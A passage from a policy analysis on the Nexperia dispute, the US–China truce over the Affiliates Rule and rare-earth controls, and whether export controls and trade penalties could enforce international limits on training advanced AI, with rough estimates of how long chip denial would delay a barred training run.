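Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia (2025) stated that the licensing requirements did not apply to it or its subsidiaries. That was correct under the old test, but the Affiliates Rule extended the requirements to Nexperia.

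American officials had already told the Dutch government in June 2025 that it was "problematic" for Nexperia's Chinese owner, Zhang Xuezheng, to remain its chief executive, according to meeting minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). They warned that the company might lose access to the American market if he stayed.

On 30 September, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. The company could no longer move parts of its business or dismiss executives without permission. Some of its executives then went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

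China responded on 4 October by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products. This mainly affected a plant in Dongguan that supplied carmakers including BMW and Volkswagen, according to the law firm Buren. Manufacturers hurried to find other suppliers. Later that month, Nexperia stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to the Dongguan plant. SemiMedia reported that Nexperia was looking for other ways to supply customers.

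The Dutch government maintained that it had acted independently. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites serious failures of governance and the risk that Europe would lose important technology. The court gave this account some support in February 2026, when it ordered a full investigation of the company and expressed doubts about, among other things, the handling of a conflict of interest. But the American warning and the timing make it hard to believe that the Affiliates Rule played no part. Even if the minister had thought only about governance, the rule made leaving Zhang in charge more damaging.

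The United States and China then settled the most urgent problem between themselves. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the White House announced that China was working to resume the chip exports, according to Automotive Logistics' *China to ensure Nexperia chip supply resumes following Trump-Xi talks*. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

The company's own dispute outlasted the truce:

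- In September 2026, Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others in China for carrying out the Dutch measures. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).
- In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it put at $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).
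- The Enterprise Chamber then told Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

By then, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026. Neither government's export rules now require any of this. The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, and even then a temporary licence allowed many transactions with subsidiaries in allied countries.

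### The truce and its extension

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended Announcement 61 and five related announcements for the same period. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the Trump administration's key concessions.

The suspension also benefited countries that had offered nothing. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it covers subsidiaries of listed companies from every country. Russia and China together have most of these subsidiaries, so the bargain with China also loosened the controls on Russia. The damage was limited, because OFAC's separate 50 percent rule still covers Russian companies whose owners are on the SDN list.

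China kept its April 2025 licensing system. It separately suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition. Despite the truce, it added other countermeasures, such as its May 2026 order against complying with oil sanctions.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the trade truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. He said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the stay on the changes to the regulations until 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry announced a matching extension on 9 November.

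| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's Announcement 61 and related controls | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths, since April 2025 | In force |

Both sets of rules will return automatically unless the governments act again. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (1 December 2026) argued that a two-month extension was not a settlement. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit.

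### When a control becomes a bargaining chip

The simple formula given earlier ignores the target's ability to hurt the sender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Affiliates Rule benefits the United States by 3 in extra security and harms China by 8, while China's rare-earth rules benefit China by 2 and harm the United States by 10. If both governments drop their rules, the United States gains 7 (10 − 3) and China gains 6 (8 − 2). The exchange makes sense whenever each side suffers more from the other's rule than it benefits from its own, so the Affiliates Rule could have been worth giving up even if it worked exactly as BIS intended.

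This changes how companies should respond to a new control. An exporter that spent money in October 2025 on tracing its customers' owners had gained little from it by mid-November. Next time it may wait to see whether the rule is still in force after the next summit. Listed companies have also gained more than a year to reduce their ownership of subsidiaries below 50 percent by selling small stakes.

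It also gives governments a reason to write controls that they intend to trade away. Nobody outside the two governments can know whether either did so in 2025. But the Trump administration soon treated another control as negotiable when it allowed sales of H200 chips in return for a share of the proceeds. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry publicly offered to keep helping with rare-earth licences and said it hoped Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies in return (Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026)).

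### Will China's leverage last?

Those who think the United States can still win this contest see the truce as a way to buy time. Egan and colleagues note that the Affiliates Rule has broad support in both parties, so it could well return. BIS can still list subsidiaries one by one. Meanwhile, high prices and fear of another cut-off are encouraging new mines and refineries outside China.

China's rare-earth mining would be easier to replace than its refining. China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, or 69 percent, while the United States mined about 45,000. China's share of refining is above 90 percent. The American company MP Materials agreed with the Defense Department in July 2025 to expand its magnet production to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant due to start up in 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, of which a little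 over 7,000 went directly to the United States. In principle, MP Materials could replace those direct purchases by the end of the decade, but not the Chinese magnets inside imported motors and electronics.

Dysprosium and terbium will probably remain scarce for longer. The Australian company Lynas began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, but in small amounts. Japan has been looking for other suppliers since China restricted its exports in 2010, and has reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60. Yet its imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Global Times headline. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing Japan's dependence, but the figure fits what is known about where dysprosium comes from.

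American leverage is shrinking too, as Huawei buys more of its chips from SMIC. China's hold on rare earths may well weaken sooner, because refining is an old technology that other countries gave up largely over cost and pollution, whereas nobody has yet matched ASML's best lithography machines. That would help the United States in a dispute in the 2030s, but American factories will still need Chinese dysprosium in January 2027.

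## Could these tools uphold limits on AI?

The United States controls exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools mainly to stay ahead of China. An agreed limit on the development of advanced AI would bind American companies too. It might cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or stop all work above a certain level of capability. The United States would be best placed to break such a limit, since it has the leading AI companies and the world's largest data centre.

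There is no limit on AI for these tools to uphold. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, describes a week in September 2026 in which 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Days later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

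Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on unspecified safety rules, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits how powerful a model a company may train. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips again just before the meeting.

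### Who would penalise Washington?

The most detailed draft of a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any smaller run above 10^22 operations.

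An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, could order a violator to give up hardware and could call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of one of its own suspected sites.

If the United States broke the limit anyway, China could act alone. Under the draft, any member may, as a last resort, sabotage or even bomb facilities where another country is building superintelligence, and the other members should not retaliate. A trade penalty would be much less dangerous, and China showed that it can impose one in 2025, when its rare-earth rules helped persuade the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

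Other countries also have leverage over American AI companies, which rely on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so none of them is likely to cut off American companies. Europe might more easily bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, as Aguirre recommends every country do. An American company would then lose its European customers, but it might accept the loss if it expected to build superintelligence first.

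Scher and colleagues mention a more direct penalty. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. The draft does not require either measure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would probably take two to five years to develop.

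China would have little reason to accept a limit that only the United States could enforce. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### How the proposals treat outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10^24 operations and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

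Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a large model, and a firm in Brazil, which is certified, builds accounting software on it. Germany, also certified, would refuse to import the software. The foreign direct product rule restricts the use of American technology abroad, while this rule would restrict imports built on uncertified AI. It would be easier to defend legally because each country would be controlling its own imports, but harder to apply because a customs officer cannot see which model helped to write a program.

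Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries should have to write these penalties into their own laws to be certified. Normally, each government must decide whether to punish a violator and hopes that others will do it instead. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law and risk its own certification. A certified country could not quietly take over the trade that others had given up. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow. The plan also leaves out military AI.

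MIRI's draft is harsher. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking tools to any country outside the agreement. Even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including many of those in phones and cars, would need authorisation. MIRI adds that members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could move on to sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and finally force.

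The same rules are meant to encourage countries to join. Only members could keep their chips and buy more under supervision. A member that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The authors acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

Trade penalties play a much smaller part in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They think a treaty without verification would be "toothless" and that states would break one that was not backed by the threat of force. In their view, the United States and China deter each other because either can sabotage the other's most threatening AI project, for example by hacking a data centre's cooling system. They would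 use export controls only against terrorists and small pariah states, and would punish buyers of smuggled chips with fines, prosecution or a ban on future shipments.

Doubts about trade penalties between superpowers fit the record of American pressure on China's oil trade. But sabotage only works against a project the other side can find, and it could start a war, so a country might reasonably want to try something else first.

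More recent proposals are less detailed about the mechanics. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, thinks in *The Closing Window* (2026) that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to cooperate. The whole arrangement could fail, though, if those states had enough untracked chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

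In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) wants countries to declare publicly that anyone who breaks an agreement will lose more than they gained. He partly hopes that a future superintelligence would learn from the declaration how to remedy the violation. Other governments could hardly rely on that. A country that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, so any penalty would have to work before the system was finished.

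### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have proposed penalties for countries that stay outside an AI limit. The closest proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect workers. As soon as it took effect, it would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws.

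Unlike existing chip controls, the bill would restrain the United States as well as other countries. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. The conditions for other countries are also very broad. They would need comparable laws on electricity bills, climate change and union jobs as well as safety, and the United States does not have all these laws itself. Hardly any country would qualify at first, so Nvidia could lose most of its foreign sales. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

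American officials have been more willing to use these tools to keep the country's lead in AI than to uphold limits on it. The Trump administration's AI plan recommends using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs", which penalise a country for its trade with a target, to align allies' export controls with America's (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls*). The Supreme Court has since removed the easiest legal basis for such tariffs. In the House, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models by querying them improperly, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

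BIS considered basing chip licence decisions on how much computing power the buyer wanted, but withdrew the proposal before issuing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Such a rule would have been closer to a cap, since it could let a hospital buy 500 chips and stop a company from buying 500,000, whatever country each was in. But as a unilateral American rule, it would still have left American companies free to buy as many as they liked.

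### Which inputs a threat can reach

Trade penalties can only deny a country things it has to get from abroad. AI developers need several such things, and some are easier for a government to withhold than others.

| Input | Who could withhold it | Main way round |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, which designs most of them, and TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors | Smuggling, or chips made at home |
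| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone | Older immersion machines |
| Servicing of tools | The companies that made the tools | Local engineers and parts from other machines |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies and their governments | Front companies, or a provider in another country |
| Unpublished model weights | The company that trained the model | Theft |
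| Published model weights | Nobody | None needed |

Controls on chipmaking tools have the most lasting effect, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. For this reason, MIRI's draft would let members buy chips from each other fairly freely but require American and Chinese consent for every sale of tools. Refusing to service the tools is one of the few measures that affect machines a country already owns, though it may take months to have an effect.

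Cloud companies can act much faster, because they keep the chips and can close an account in minutes. Export rules were written mainly for goods that cross a border, but a customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia never receives the chip. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* discusses the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap. Renting could even help uphold an AI limit if inspectors were already watching the chips in member countries, because an outsider that rented those chips would be training its models under supervision.

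Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, present a different problem. Barnett says the best openly published models are about one terabyte in size. A fast home connection of one gigabit a second could download that in a little over two hours. The most capable models may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run a copy.

Once a company has published its weights, neither American tool can control who downloads them. The foreign direct product rule works by requiring sellers to get a licence, but there is no seller when a student downloads a free file from a mirror site. American export rules also generally exclude published software and information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration later announced it would drop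 the rule. Secondary sanctions work through banks and large companies that have something to lose, but a free download involves no payment for a bank to refuse. The sanctions law, IEEPA, also restricts the president's power over "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether model weights count.

The threat of sanctions could still stop a company from publishing a model's weights, especially if it sells a lot in the United States. Punishing the company afterwards would not undo the release. Barnett argues that even if everyone promised to delete their copies, other countries could not check that they had done so.

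Governments might still try to stop people from making published models more capable. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, but it lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without supervision. By the draft's figures, 16 of them could perform that many operations in about ten weeks. The limit would prevent much larger improvements, and the draft relies on the models published so far being relatively harmless.

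### How much time could denial buy?

Suppose a barred training run needs 500,000 H100s, a little under half the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre. An outsider that starts with none and makes 20,000 a month at home would take 25 months to get enough. If smugglers bring in another 10,000 a month, it would take about 17 months. If the outsider could buy freely, 500,000 would be only about eight days of Nvidia's 2026 output, so denying it chips would account for nearly all the delay.

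This assumes that the run always needs the same number of chips. In practice, researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the requirement halves every year, the outsider has enough chips after t months, when

20,000 × t = 500,000 × 0.5^(t/12).

That gives about 12 months without smuggling and 10 months with it.

Halving is a cautious assumption. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The figure of 20,000 chips a month is more realistic. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Huawei could make the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s a month with only Chinese memory, compared with about 73,000 a month in 2026 while its stockpile of foreign memory lasts.

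| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | 20,000 chips a month | 30,000 a month | 73,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| To a half | 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| To a third | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| To a sixtieth | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |

Stopping the smugglers gains eight months if training methods do not improve, but only two if the computing power needed for training falls to a third each year. In that case, better methods matter more than smuggled chips. MIRI's draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs, but American coercion could do little to enforce the research ban. Taking away chips may slow research somewhat, since experiments require them. In the long run, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better methods will make it possible to build superintelligence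 on widely available hardware.

The table may also overstate how effective denial would be, because it assumes China starts with no chips when it already has many. The data centre in Horinger alone holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, which would reduce the first figure from 25 months to 21. However, the table also leaves out the time needed to build a data centre and train the model, which would add to the delay.

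Where the limit is set matters even more. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, one month's output in the example, would need only about 14 hours to perform the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft forbids. Trade penalties cannot uphold such a low limit against a country that makes its own chips. Enforcing it there would require inspectors in the country's data centres. Denying chips could work for much longer against a country with no chip industry and few imported chips.

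A year's delay could still be valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused. Denying chips to the next country in line could extend those two years, though not indefinitely.

### Penalties that members agree in advance

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how members can penalise outsiders without any one country imposing its law on the rest. From 1990, members had to stop importing the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries, and most stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained them. A country that had not joined could avoid the bans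 by showing that it observed the treaty's limits, much as the United States later exempted countries whose export controls on Russia were similar to its own.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and its trade bans probably helped. South Korea, for example, exported cars and refrigerators, which the bans could have affected, and joined in 1992. But the bans were not the only reason countries joined, because companies had found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. There is no equally good substitute for the AI that limits would prohibit, although members could share the benefits of permitted AI.

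The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, but decided this was impractical. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a car designed with forbidden AI looks like any other car.

In a 2015 paper on "climate clubs", the economist William Nordhaus proposed a penalty that requires no such tracing. Countries in the club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on everything they import from countries that refuse to join. In his model, which divides the world into 15 regions, no effective club survives without a penalty. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent is enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100 a ton, some regions stay out even with a 10 percent tariff.

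The tariff works because members gain from charging it. A country that shuts out a foreign bank loses that bank's business, but a large club that taxes imports collects revenue and pushes some of the cost onto foreign sellers, so its threat is easier to believe. But Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation, and his plan would require changes to international trade law.

His results are less encouraging for AI, because they show that a penalty has to grow with the sacrifice it is meant to enforce. A country that exports $200 billion of goods a year to members would pay at most $6 billion under a 3 percent tariff. That could easily persuade a country with no prospect of leading in AI, but not a government that expected superintelligence to bring it military dominance. For that government, B in Janeba's game would be greater than the loss of every foreign market, so no trade threat would work.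 MIRI hopes governments will come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, so that building it no longer looks like a gain.

Under either arrangement, a country that supplied an outsider would also be an outsider or a member breaking its promise. There would be no innocent third parties like those that have complained about American sanctions since 1982, and a company would simply obey its own government's law.

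### Could American coercion be a substitute?

Supporters of using American power can argue that the world may not have time for a treaty, which could take years to negotiate while the computing power needed for a dangerous model kept falling. The United States can act quickly, as it did over Russia and Huawei. The suppliers that matter are still few and depend heavily on American technology. The United States could also offer the same bargain it offered over Russia, exempting any country that adopted similar limits on AI.

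One objection is that the United States would be enforcing a rule that nobody could enforce against it. Other countries would have good reason to suspect that it wanted to protect its lead, particularly given the H200 sales to China and the partly commercial aims of the MATCH Act. A future president could also lift the limit at home and keep enforcing it abroad.

The United States could answer part of this by binding itself first. Congress could write the limit into law and let foreign inspectors into American data centres. These steps would cost American companies a great deal, so they would be hard to dismiss as a trick. The Sanders bill would take the first step in a limited way, but it has little support. Because Congress could repeal the law, it would also be a weaker guarantee than a switch controlled by China, which would work whatever Congress decided.

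A second objection is that coercion weakens the leverage it relies on. Huawei looked harder for Chinese suppliers after each American rule, and every new supplier adds to the factories that inspectors would have to watch. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is feasible mainly because few factories make them, and expects it to become much harder if production spreads. On this argument, each control that the United States uses to stay ahead makes a later limit harder to verify.

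Supporters can reply that China would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway and is still far behind. Waiting would not preserve American leverage, because better training methods reduce the value of every chip the United States withholds. These are good reasons to act early but weaker reasons to act alone, since a Chinese chip industry that is small compared with Nvidia could still exceed a low limit within days.

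Coercion also cannot secure everything needed to enforce a limit on AI. The threat of losing chips can make a company stop selling to an outsider, but it is much less likely to make the Chinese government open its military data centres to inspectors. Without inspections, the United States could not tell whether China was complying with the limit. In Janeba's model, too, an ordinary threat works only if whoever makes it can check what the target does.

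These tools would be more likely to uphold limits on AI if China had already agreed to the limits. In the Iranian and Russian cases, China was the largest buyer or supplier that American pressure could not fully reach. If China agreed, that role would fall to much smaller countries, none of which could replace both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. The United States and China could then threaten a reluctant country with the loss of both their markets, and each could push the other to enforce the rules on its own companies. China's blocking orders would no longer protect companies that broke the rules.

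Smaller countries would still have reason to object. MIRI's draft gives the two powers a veto over every important decision, including changes to the limit. Other members would have to follow the rules and could only recommend changes to them. India or France might see little difference between that and American coercion. Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI companies seats on the governing board, which would slow decisions but might make the penalties easier to accept.
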